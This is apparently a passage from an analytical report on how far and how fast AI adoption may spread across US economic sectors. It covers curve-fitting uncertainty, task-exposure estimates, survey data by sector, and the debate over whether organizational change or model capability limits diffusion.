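Another year of data would probably distinguish a ceiling of 30% from one of 100%, but it would hardly distinguish 50% from 100%. Figures from between the two dates are of limited help because the 30% and 100% curves differ by only 0.8 points at the midpoint. With about 20,000 responses a round, sampling error alone is about 0.3 points, and the changes in wording add further error.

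The forecasting review describes a more systematic approach, in which researchers fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and tabulated how uncertain the ceiling is for different levels of noise and different portions of the curve covered by the data. The review also recommends trying several fits and preferring the one with the highest ceiling, to offset the usual bias. That is sensible for a curve in its early stages, but it depends on the bias being downward, and Bemmaor and Lee showed that it isn't always.

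Testing on held-back data can expose a poor model early. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted several models to part of its data and used them to predict later quarters. The Bass model's average error was 47%, compared with 16% for a model of how individual households weigh buying now against waiting. The study attributes the Bass model's poor result to adoption being too early for the data to have formed an S-curve.

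A good short-term forecast doesn't prove that the ceiling is right. In the example with ceilings of $100 billion and $1,000 billion, a forecaster who chose the wrong curve at year −4 would be only 5% out a year later. A more demanding test is to refit the curve to the data available at several past dates and compare the ceilings. If the fitted ceiling rises every time new data arrive, it is probably just following adoption upward, and the latest estimate is no more reliable than the earlier ones.

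## How high the ceiling is in each sector

Forecasters can rarely tell from early data where adoption will level off, but they can estimate a sector's ceiling in steps. They start with all the work in the sector, estimate how much of it AI could do, and subtract the part that firms will keep giving to people because of cost, rules or liability. Each step requires an assumption, but readers can check and change each one separately.

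### Exposure, cost and permission

The calculation multiplies three shares:

ceiling = E × C × P

E is task exposure, the share of the work that AI could speed up or do. C is the share of that exposed work where AI is cheaper than people. P is the share of the work meeting both conditions that laws, liability and customers allow a firm to hand over to AI. Physical work mostly lowers E, because the usual exposure scores already count lifting, driving and cleaning as tasks a language model can't do. Lowering P for physical work as well would count it twice.

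Many estimates of E build on work begun in 2023 by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated job tasks by how much of each one AI could complete at high quality, using five categories from none to all. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model research group, converts these ratings into a percentage for each occupation.

Arnon counts a task as 0% exposed if AI could do less than half of it, 70% if AI could do half to 90%, 95% if AI could do 90% to 99%, and 100% if AI could do all of it. A job with two tasks rated below half, one at half to 90% and one at 90% to 99% therefore has an exposure of (0 + 0 + 70 + 95)/4, or about 41%.

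A bank can serve as the worked example. The exposure figures in the table are Arnon's, but the split of the payroll is invented.

| Staff | Share of payroll | Exposure | Exposed share of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial operations | 35% | 68.4% | 23.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 25% | 75.5% | 18.9% |
| Sales | 15% | 60.1% | 9.0% |
| Management | 15% | 49.9% | 7.5% |
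| Computing | 10% | 62.6% | 6.3% |
| Whole bank | 100% | – | 65.6% |

AI could do or speed up about 66% of the bank's work, measured by pay. Arnon assumes that firms will eventually find AI worth using for 23% of exposed tasks, which would be about 15% of the bank's payroll. If rules on lending and customer data excluded a fifth of that, the ceiling would be about 12%.

A bank won't knowingly pay more for AI than the AI saves, so its ceiling in dollars also depends on the size of the saving. Arnon takes an average saving in labor costs of about 25% from studies of customer service, writing, programming and other work, and expects it to reach 40% over the coming decades. If the bank's average salary is $100,000, a 25% saving on 12% of payroll is worth about $3,000 per employee a year, or $250 a month.

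| Share of exposed work where AI is cheaper | Saving on that work | Share of payroll affected | Most the bank would pay per employee per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 25% | 12% | $250 |
| 60% | 25% | 31% | $660 |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | $1,050 |

The 60% is another invented figure, included to show how much the ceiling depends on C. The highest result is about four times the lowest, but even $250 is about 15 times the $16.32 a month that the median paying firm on Ramp spends per employee. The true gap is probably smaller, because the bank also has to pay to connect AI to its systems and check the results, and those costs come out of the same saving.

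Coding shows how the method can go wrong. Computing occupations have an exposure of 62.6%, so with C at 23% and a 25% saving, a programmer who earns $150,000 would justify spending about $450 a month on AI. Anthropic says its heaviest Claude Code users cost their employers up to about $1,500 a month. The calculation assumes that a sector will do the same work for less money, but programmers also use AI to write software that nobody would have paid for at the old price. Arnon acknowledges that the projections leave out new products and tasks. A bottom-up ceiling is therefore more reliable for work that doesn't expand much when it gets cheaper, such as processing payrolls, and is likely to be too low for software.

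### How much exposed work is worth automating

C is the least certain of the three shares. Arnon's 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' (2024) study of a different kind of AI, computer vision, which interprets images. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) summarize that study as finding that most potential uses are unattractive if firms have to build the models themselves.

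Building a model is a fixed cost. If a product inspection system costs $200,000 a year to build and run, a factory should buy it if it would save $500,000, but not if it would save $50,000. A general-purpose language model has already been built, and a small firm can subscribe for a few dollars a month per user. C is therefore probably well above 23% for writing, research and analysis. It may be about 23% for work that needs a system trained on the firm's own data.

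Arnon estimates that 40% of labor income across the US economy is exposed to AI. Multiplying this by 23% gives just under 10% of GDP, if exposed work makes up the same share of output as of pay. Arnon expects the figure to reach about 15% over the next two decades, because exposed sectors are growing faster than others and AI will become profitable for more tasks.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose framework Arnon follows, used the same ratings and put exposure at about 20%. Most of the difference comes from tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, which Acemoglu left out and Arnon included. If Arnon also gave a small weight to tasks where AI could do less than half, exposure would be 48%. With C held at 23%, the three versions give ceilings of 4.6%, 9.2% and 11%, and they differ only in what they count as exposed.

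Arnon then assumes that firms will approach the ceiling along a curve that combines the adoption of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. The projection extends this curve to 35 years after a technology's first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT, released in 2022. The earlier technologies reached 40% to 50% of workers by the end of their first decade, then spread much more slowly. On this path, firms would put AI almost fully to use within about 15 years. AI's contribution to annual productivity growth would peak at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fade as adoption saturates.

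The share of workers using AI is already above this path. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. But Arnon's adoption rate counts the tasks where AI is profitable, and a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week has adopted it for very few of them. Bick and colleagues also find that average weekly hours of use at work among users have stayed flat since late 2024. These hours exclude time when agents run while their users do something else, so depth of use may have grown more than this suggests.

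### Exposure compared with actual use

Bick and colleagues provide the best check on whether exposure scores predict where workers use AI. They surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker was shown the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked the ones they did, then the ones generative AI regularly helped with.

Several published exposure scores, including three by Eloundou and colleagues, accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in reported AI use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. The score that assumed the least capable AI was among those that accounted for the least variation.

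Office and administrative support has the highest exposure of any group in Arnon's estimates, at 75.5%, but only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI at work, compared with 78.8% of software developers. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may use it less because they have modest technical skills and face privacy or compliance rules. Use is higher than exposure scores predict in occupations where people have a lot of freedom to decide how they work.

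They explain the pattern with a version of the threshold model in which the cost of using AI depends on the task, the person and the combination of the two. Workers with identical tasks can therefore make different choices, and often do. Four in five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but the highest rate for any task is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

If the average for each ten-point band is its midpoint, the published distribution of tasks implies that generative AI regularly helps with about a fifth of workers' tasks. That is about twice Arnon's long-run ceiling, but the two numbers measure different things. A worker who has a chatbot reword one paragraph of each monthly report counts as using AI for reports, though it may save only a few minutes. If both estimates are about right, the share of tasks that AI helps with already exceeds the share of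 work that it will eventually make cheaper, and most of the remaining growth would have to come from deeper use within tasks.

Anthropic's 2026 comparison of what AI could do in each occupation with what people use it for relies on chat logs. Bick and colleagues doubt measures built this way, including one by Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic. The software that classifies the chats usually has access to the text but not the user's job, so a lawyer who asks for changes to a contract can be counted as an editor. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it as a task. The correlations between four measures of AI use by task, one from a survey and three from the logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, are all below 0.4.

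Chat logs are likely to make AI's unused potential look too large in occupations such as law, where editing is part of a larger job. They also overcount the design of computer systems, so they may make computing look closer to its ceiling than it is.

### Use by sector

The table combines the latest Census Bureau figures with Arnon's exposure estimates. The July figures for information, professional services and finance come from an analysis by the office company WeWork, reported by Poets&Quants for Undergrads alongside *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. The winter figures come from the Bureau's detailed AI supplement, as summarized in the Minneapolis Fed article *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026). *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) provides the averages for 2023 to 2025. Figures marked "older question" predate the Bureau's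 broader wording, so they are not comparable with the later ones.

| Sector | US businesses using AI | Period | Earlier figure | Exposure of one main occupation group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 43.7% | July 2026 | 39.7% in early May | Computing, 62.6% |
| Professional services | 37.6% | July 2026 | About 33% at the end of 2025 | Legal, 47.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | July 2026 | About 30% at the end of 2025 | Business and financial operations, 68.4% |
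| Education | Roughly 30% to 40% | Winter 2025–26 | – | Teaching and library work, 29.5% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | Late October 2026 | 18.1% in mid-November 2025 | Health practitioners, 23.1% |
| Retail | About 14% | Early May 2026 | Little changed since December | Sales, 60.1% |
| Manufacturing | About 12% | Winter 2025–26 | About 5% in autumn 2025 (older question) | Production, 14.4% |
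| Construction | Under 10% | Winter 2025–26 | 1.4% on average, 2023–25 (older question) | Construction trades, 8.9% |
| Hotels and restaurants | Under 10% | Winter 2025–26 | 1.6% on average, 2023–25 (older question) | Food preparation and serving, 18.1% |
| Government | Not surveyed | – | – | Office support, 75.5% |

### Information, professional services and finance

In July, 77% of information businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 43.7% of the whole sector. Few large software companies are therefore left to adopt it. Most of the remaining non-users are small businesses, and many of these aren't software companies, since the sector also includes publishers and telecommunications firms. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, only 34% of information businesses that use generative AI use it for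 coding. The limit on AI spending in this sector now depends mostly on how much each business uses AI.

Many programmers work in professional services, which include computer services firms as well as law, accounting, consulting, advertising and engineering. The Bureau's figure covers the whole sector, so it can't show which of these industries is close to its ceiling. Exposure is 47.5% for legal occupations and 40.7% for architecture and engineering.

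Liability probably sets the ceiling for law. Garcia Luna reports that businesses use AI less for legal and compliance work than for marketing or IT, and suggests that professional liability makes them cautious. In the formula, legal work has a fairly high E and a low P. A law firm can still use AI for research and first drafts, because a lawyer checks and signs the result. This raises the number of lawyers who use AI, but they still have to spend hours checking its work.

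Finance had about the same exposure as computing in the bank example, and its use of AI has risen quickly. The share of finance and insurance businesses using AI rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to 36.0% in July. In late 2025, these businesses expected a rise of about 3 percentage points within six months, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization. Use is much higher among workers than among firms. Allen found that 63% of finance workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, as did 62% in professional services. Personal financial advisors are among the heaviest users of any occupation, at 79.7%.

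AI adoption at banks and insurers seems to be limited mainly by which decisions they can hand over to AI. A mistake in a marketing email is easy to fix, but a wrongly refused loan can lead to a lawsuit. If P rather than C is the limit, cheaper tokens will do little to raise the ceiling in finance.

### Health care, education and government

In health care and social assistance, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in mid-November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, slightly above the 24.6% for all businesses. The start and end points exaggerate the growth. The November figure was the lowest in the series, and the next round's was 21.4%. The October figure was 2.8 points higher than the previous round's, and the share fell to 24.6% in the following round, when the Bureau also changed the question's wording.

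Averages over six rounds are steadier. The health care average, from Kent Applied's two-week figures, rose from 20.7% in the first 12 weeks to 25.0% in the 12 weeks to early October. The average for all businesses rose from 17.9% to 23.3%, so health care's lead shrank from 2.8 points to 1.7. By late October it was 0.3 points.

AI use also varies within the sector, with nursing and residential care facilities using it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. That fits what their staff do. In Bick and colleagues' survey, no respondent used generative AI to collect specimens, take patients' measurements or prepare treatment areas, and only 10.4% of licensed practical nurses used it for any part of their job. Health practitioners have an exposure of 23.1% and health support workers 15.5%. Much of the sector's ceiling therefore probably depends on paperwork, such as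 notes, billing and scheduling, rather than care.

Education is close behind the leading sectors in AI use, but its main occupations have much lower exposure, at 29.5%. A teacher can use AI to prepare worksheets or write to parents and still spend most of the day in a classroom. Breadth could therefore approach 100% while depth stays low. In late 2025, education was among the sectors that expected the largest rises in AI use within six months, of 5 to 6 points. Because the Bureau surveys only businesses, its figure should cover private schools, colleges and training companies but not public school systems.

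The same restriction leaves out government, so there is no comparable figure for it. Arnon's exposure estimates do show that the ceiling varies across government agencies. A benefits office that spends half its payroll on clerical staff, a fifth each on managers and social workers, and a tenth on financial specialists would have an exposure of about 60%, nearly as high as the bank's. A police department that spends 80% of its payroll on officers and 10% each on clerks and managers would have an exposure of about 29%.

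High exposure may not lead to high use in a benefits office. Its clerks handle private records and follow fixed procedures, two of the conditions that Bick and colleagues associate with lower use than exposure scores predict. To estimate P for this kind of office, a forecaster would need evidence from the rules themselves, such as whether a person must sign each decision.

### Manufacturing, retail, hospitality and construction

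About 12% of manufacturing businesses used AI last winter, but a far larger share of manufacturing workers did. Allen reports that the share of manufacturing workers using generative AI rose by 14.5 percentage points, or 58%, in the year to November 2025, which implies a rise from 25% to about 40%. The gap between businesses and workers exists partly because large firms employ many of the workers, as in the economy as a whole. Some employees also use AI at businesses that don't count themselves as users.

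Production work has an exposure of only 14.4%, and businesses are least likely to use AI for production, distribution and sourcing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The ceiling for language models in a factory therefore depends mostly on its office work. Machines that handle physical tasks could raise the ceiling, but factories have adopted such machines slowly. Goldschlag notes that 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot began operating.

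Exposure scores for broad occupational groups can be misleading for retail. Sales occupations have an exposure of 60.1%, higher than management or law, but only about 14% of retail businesses used AI in May, and 17% expected to within six months. The sales group also includes people who sell insurance or software by phone and email, while shop assistants spend more time with goods and customers. Among stockers and order fillers, 14.8% use generative AI. Online retailers probably have a much higher ceiling than shops because they handle large amounts of text, images and customer messages.

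Hotels and restaurants have less work exposed to AI, and fewer than 10% of them used it last winter. Among fast food and counter workers, 11.3% use generative AI at work. A chatbot can explain a menu to customers, but nobody in Bick and colleagues' survey used AI for this. A waiter already at the table can answer a question faster than the customer can type it, so C is close to zero for this task.

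Construction probably has the lowest ceiling of the nine sectors the Bureau covers here. Suppose a building contractor spends 75% of its payroll on construction trades, 10% each on office staff and managers, and 5% on estimators and accountants. Its exposure is about 23%. The last three groups receive a quarter of the pay but do about 70% of the exposed work, so the contractor's ceiling depends mainly on bids, schedules and invoices. Contractors that buy AI for those jobs could still raise the sector's breadth far above its current level.

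### Errors in the sector rates

The ranking of sectors is much more reliable than the estimated changes within each one. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's rate at 1 to 3 points. If it is 2 points in each of two rounds, the standard error of the change is about 2.8 points, so a rise of 4 or 5 points could easily be chance. For the information sector, Yu and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for late March, the Census Bureau reported 39.7% for early May, and WeWork's analysis found 43.7% for July. These figures don't establish that use fell and then recovered. The Bureau found no significant change in information or finance between December and May.

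Estimates for small groups are even noisier. In WeWork's analysis, 62.7% of finance businesses with 100 to 249 employees used AI in July, compared with 42.2% of larger ones. The largest firms usually have the highest rates in Allen's data, so this reversal is more likely to be sampling error than a real difference.

Even the ranking of sectors depends on the source. Manufacturing is third in the St. Louis Fed's ordering of Ramp's industries, ahead of retail and health care, but it is behind both in the Census figures. The rankings may differ because Ramp's manufacturers are unusual, or because clinics rely more on free and built-in AI tools that don't appear in payment data. Either would put health care too low in Ramp's order.

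Allen notes that official statistics class pharmaceutical companies as manufacturers and life sciences research firms as professional services, though many people would think of both as health care. Counting these heavy users as health care would raise the sector's adoption rate and its apparent ceiling.

Employers' opinions suggest a ceiling on breadth of about 65%. Last winter, 56.2% of American businesses said they did not plan to use AI within six months. Of those that explained why, 61.6% said AI did not apply to their business, which implies that about 35% of all businesses see no use for it. This is a weak limit, because the second most common obstacle was not knowing what AI can do, and a business that doesn't know that isn't well placed to judge whether AI applies.

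### Breadth without depth

A sector's rate of AI use is a poor measure of how much of its work AI does. In the Bureau's supplement, 57% of the firms using AI used it in only one to three of the 15 business functions it asked about. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI.

About 10% of adopters said AI now did a task that an employee used to do. Of those, 7.1% said it had taken over a large number of tasks, nearly triple the 2.4% of two years earlier. If a fifth of businesses use AI, only about one American business in 700 has handed over many tasks to it.

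Yu and colleagues tried to measure directly how deeply the largest companies use AI. They had a language model score S&P 500 firms from 1 to 5, using every paragraph about AI in the annual reports the firms filed with the US securities regulator between 2016 and 2025. A firm scores 4 if it uses AI in production and expects financial results from it, and 5 if AI is central to its strategy and embedded across its operations. In 2025, 10% of firms scored 4 and 11% scored 5, for a combined 21%, up from 5% in 2022.

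In the technology sector, 62% of firms scored 4 or 5. The rate elsewhere is less clear because the published figures are inconsistent. If 62% of the 76 technology firms scored that high, they would make up about 45% of the high scorers, but the paper gives 67%. Depending on which figure is right, between about 8% and 14% of the other firms use AI this deeply, so deep use outside the technology sector is still rare even among the country's largest companies.

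The method has its own biases. Companies face penalties for false statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration, but they choose what to mention. A bank that uses AI heavily in its back office may see no reason to tell investors. Technology companies often sell AI as well as use it, so their reports discuss it at length and their high scores partly reflect their products.

A better estimate of depth in each sector would need the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what their employers spend on it. The British government's survey covers all three. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. It is the survey's second round, so researchers can track how depth changes in Britain, though Britain's mix of industries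 differs from America's.

Estimates of exposure also go out of date. Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks by what a language model of about GPT-4's ability could do, and later models can do much more. Arnon's scheme counts a task as zero if AI can do 45% of it, but as 70% if AI can do 55% of it. A modest improvement in models can therefore raise a sector's ceiling sharply if AI can already do just under half of many of its tasks.

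Arnon estimates that 29% of American jobs have some exposed work but less than half of it exposed, and another 29% have none. Better language models would raise the ceiling mainly for the first group. For jobs such as cleaning, where exposure is 2.6%, the ceiling will hardly rise until machines can do the physical part.

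## Why other sectors lag, and whether better models would help

Most sectors use much less AI than their task exposure would allow, and people who study adoption disagree about why. If hospitals, law firms and public offices lag because current models can't do enough of their work, better models should increase adoption there quickly. Automated AI research would then raise the adoption ceilings that matter most for future revenue. If these sectors lag because organizations change slowly, better models would make little difference for years. Growth would still spread from coding to other sectors, but AI companies couldn't speed it up by doing more research.

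### Slow organizations

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations determine how fast AI spreads. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, which may require firms to reorganize or legislators to change the law. A breakthrough speeds up invention but does not by itself speed up the later stages. Diffusion, they write, "is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change," and for earlier general-purpose technologies it took decades.

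"AI as Normal Technology" gives its best evidence for decisions with serious consequences. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models fail in ways that testers miss. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

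But the sepsis tool is equally consistent with the view that better models would speed adoption. Hospitals had good reason to distrust a tool that didn't work, and a better one might have spread faster.

The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues shows how little can change inside firms that have adopted AI. Although 69% of firms used it, executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and about nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity. They expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4%, or less than 0.5% a year, and employment falling 0.7%. But only 75% expected their firms to be using AI by then, so they seem to think the share of firms using it is already close to its ceiling.

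The survey's timing makes it weak evidence about the cause. Yotzov and colleagues ran it between November 2025 and January 2026 and asked about the previous three years, so the answers mostly describe models that predate capable agents. Executives would have seen little effect from weak models even if their organizations had changed quickly.

The history of computers supports the organizational account more directly. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that each dollar spent on computing and communications hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and reorganized work. Spending on reorganization didn't pick up until the mid-1990s, about a decade after personal computers reached office desks. Goldman thinks this spending now lags AI hardware by a wider margin than it lagged computer hardware then. The wider gap is less worrying than it sounds, because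 AI companies and cloud providers buy most AI hardware years before their customers will use it, whereas in the 1980s the firm that bought the computer usually had to reorganize.

### Missing abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects this explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, under the heading "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". "Cope" is slang for a comforting excuse.

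Patel argues that if AI models could work like capable employees, firms would gladly spend trillions of dollars on tokens. Since firms don't, Patel concludes that the models can't yet do the work. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and firms hire all the time even though recruits are expensive to find, slow to train and sometimes a bad choice. An AI that could work like a capable employee would be much easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had proved itself.

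Patel thinks the main ability models lack is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was an ordinary image classification problem, so a company could train a model to do it. Patel agrees, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that depend on local knowledge. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each of these tasks.

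The hiring comparison is persuasive for ordinary office work but much less so for licensed work. A hospital that hires a nurse can rely on exams, professional registers and malpractice insurance, and a surgeon who moves abroad often has to requalify before operating. Few such arrangements exist for AI, so it could still take years before a model as good as a nurse is allowed to do a nurse's job.

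The gap between AI revenue and the world's wage bill has also narrowed. In December 2025 Patel put it at four orders of magnitude. Anthropic's run rate alone was $81 billion in October 2026, about one six-hundredth of the $50 trillion Patel gives for the wage bill, so the gap is now less than three orders of magnitude.

### Fast, but not instant

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between these two. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he describes a world where things are "extremely fast, but not instant". He sees one exponential in what the models can do and a slightly later one in their spread through the economy.

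Amodei's main example is Claude Code, which any developer can set up easily but which startups adopt many months sooner than large companies do. At large companies, lawyers have to review it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and managers have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to thousands of developers. Since the product and the type of work are the same in both kinds of firm, the comparison suggests that organizational hurdles alone can delay adoption by months. It isn't evidence for delays of decades.

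Amodei also accepts that models still lack some abilities. They need to operate a computer reliably before they can take over many office jobs. On OSWorld, a test of that skill, their scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. He says learning on the job would help but probably isn't essential, because a model can read days or weeks' worth of material before it starts a task.

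Amodei expected AI that could match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five. He bought less computing power than that forecast alone would justify, because being wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company.

Anthropic benefits if customers and investors believe in fast adoption, but Amodei's numbers have held up so far. He put the company's revenue run rate at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, described growth of tenfold a year, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. At a tenfold pace, the run rate would have reached about $68 billion by the end of October, and the actual figure was higher, even after the slow summer. But much of that revenue came from coding, so it is weak evidence of how fast hospitals or insurers will adopt AI.

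### After agents improved

The arrival of much better agents in late 2025 was a rare chance to test these explanations, because the models changed suddenly and organizations did not. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, dates the change to Claude Opus 4.5. He says tens of thousands of programmers began reporting in December that they could leave Claude to do substantial projects by itself. Anthropic's revenue run rate went from about $10 billion to $47 billion by May. In coding, then, limited capability had been holding back depth of use, and firms responded within months once the models improved.

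The episode also counts against Patel's diagnosis. Wiblin points out that the jump came without visible progress in models' ability to learn on the job. More data and computing power made each step more reliable, until handing over a well-specified task became faster than doing it by hand.

Patel argued to Amodei that coding is special because a code base is a written record of almost everything a new programmer needs to know, and few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that this supports his own view, because if reading the record replaces six months of learning on the job, a model can learn enough by reading. Both could be right, in which case better models would spread quickly in work that people have written down, such as tax or insurance claims, and slowly where most of the knowledge is in people's heads.

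Evidence from outside software is thinner. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its centrally managed product for organizations. The product's output, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output from firms that had adopted it by June grew nearly fourfold, or about 17% a month, and accounted for about half of the total growth. Almost all of the growth came from ordinary ChatGPT rather than agents, and the most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together.

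So depth of use was rising fast in general office work too. But the nine-month total doesn't show whether growth sped up in December, and newer models may just write longer answers. Bick and colleagues' surveys found no rise in users' weekly hours, though they didn't count unattended agents. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, just before the agents took off, so its figures from before and after aren't comparable.

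Customer support's share of AI spending on Ramp surged only after June 2026. If better agents caused the surge, it started about half a year after they arrived. That would fit Amodei's account better than either of the others, though the data cover only one department on one payments platform.

### Firms with the same product

Chatterji and colleagues find that firms with ChatGPT Enterprise differ widely in how fast they take it up, how many staff use it and what they use it for. This suggests that capability isn't the only thing that matters, since firms that bought the same product for similar work would otherwise use it in similar ways. American public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger than those that didn't and spent more on research and on selling and administration.

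These differences don't isolate the effect of organization, because the firms do different work. Marketing and communications staff sent more messages than executives, and employees early in their careers sent many more than senior ones. A junior analyst may write more documents than a director, or may be more willing to try a new tool. The non-adopters may also use another company's AI, which wouldn't appear in OpenAI's records.

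*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) argues that firms that treated remote work as an investment in lasting capabilities, not as a temporary measure, are better placed to deploy generative AI. Task exposure alone therefore can't predict which firms adopt. The study measures adoption through hiring, so it may miss staff who started using a chatbot on their own.

Yotzov and colleagues found that older firms and firms with older directors were less likely to use AI. Because a director's age doesn't change what a model can do, the link with directors' age is good evidence that something in the organization matters, unless older directors happen to run firms with less work suited to AI. This finding is about whether firms use AI, though, and a firm that adopts late may later use it as heavily as earlier adopters.

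### The reasons people give

In the Census Bureau's winter survey, businesses with no plans to use AI mostly said that it didn't apply to them. The next most common obstacle was not knowing what AI can do. Both answers are ambiguous. A roofer who says AI doesn't apply may have tried it and found that it can't fix roofs, or may never have considered using it for estimates and invoices. Better models would help in the first case, but in the second, current models could already help.

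Some employees avoid the AI their firms provide. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which over 54% of respondents had avoided their employer's AI in the previous month and done the work by hand. In another, 29% of knowledge workers admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. AI companies commissioned that research and may gain from presenting resistance as a problem to solve. Doing the work by hand may also be a sensible response to a tool that makes mistakes.

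A better model would remove that reason but could strengthen another. Among the self-described saboteurs, 30% said they didn't want AI to take their job, and they would have more to fear from a model that could do the job.

Supporters of rapid diffusion think that sufficiently capable AI would get around such obstacles. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their argument that future systems could adapt to each organization and solve their own deployment problems, while competition would push reluctant firms to adopt. An AI could rewrite old software or draft the documents for a security review, but it couldn't sign the review unless the firm allowed that. The analysis suggests that the dispute may not be settled until systems far more capable than today's meet real barriers.

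### Clean tasks and messy ones

Model tests partly support the explanation that other sectors lag because models aren't capable enough. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, Wiblin reports that AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But on AA-Briefcase, where models do a month of office work with thousands of disorganized files, the same model fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

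Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés struggle, so the loss proves little. The mistakes are more informative because they came from poor planning, not from unwillingness to let the AI act. Stronger models have come out since these tests in mid-2026, but nobody has a good measure of whether the gap between how well models do clean and messy work is closing.

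How messy a task is for AI depends on the organization as well as the model, however. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that much of what organizations know is unwritten, so AI products must learn it sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. A company can make a task less messy by writing down its procedures, and a better model needs less of that help.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) show how this can produce sudden changes in use. In their model, work is a sequence of steps, and a firm can hand several adjacent steps to AI as a chain. Suppose a report has three steps, which take a person 30, 8 and 30 minutes. AI can do any of them almost instantly, but a person needs 10 minutes to check each result. The firm gives AI the two long steps and has a person do the short one, because doing it takes less time than checking it. The report then takes 28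 minutes of a person's time. If AI becomes reliable enough to do all three steps with a single 15-minute check at the end, the total drops to 15 minutes, and AI also takes over the short step, which was previously faster to do by hand.

Smaller improvements might not have changed anything, since a chain that needed a 30-minute check would have been slower than the old arrangement. Better models can therefore have no effect on a firm for several releases and then a large one. A firm can also rearrange its work so that the steps AI does well are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in current use, where AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighboring ones.

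### Weak links

Even if firms adopt AI eagerly, the steps it can't do limit what they gain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these steps weak links. For example, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but thinks the effect on economic growth will be modest in the medium term.

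Take an insurance claim that needs ten hours of work, eight at a desk and two inspecting the damage. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, it takes 48 minutes. The inspection still takes two hours, so the claim needs 2.8 hours in all, and the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. The formula for software releases works here too, with s in place of the eightfold speed-up and x as the share of the work that AI speeds up:

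1 / (1 − x + x/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

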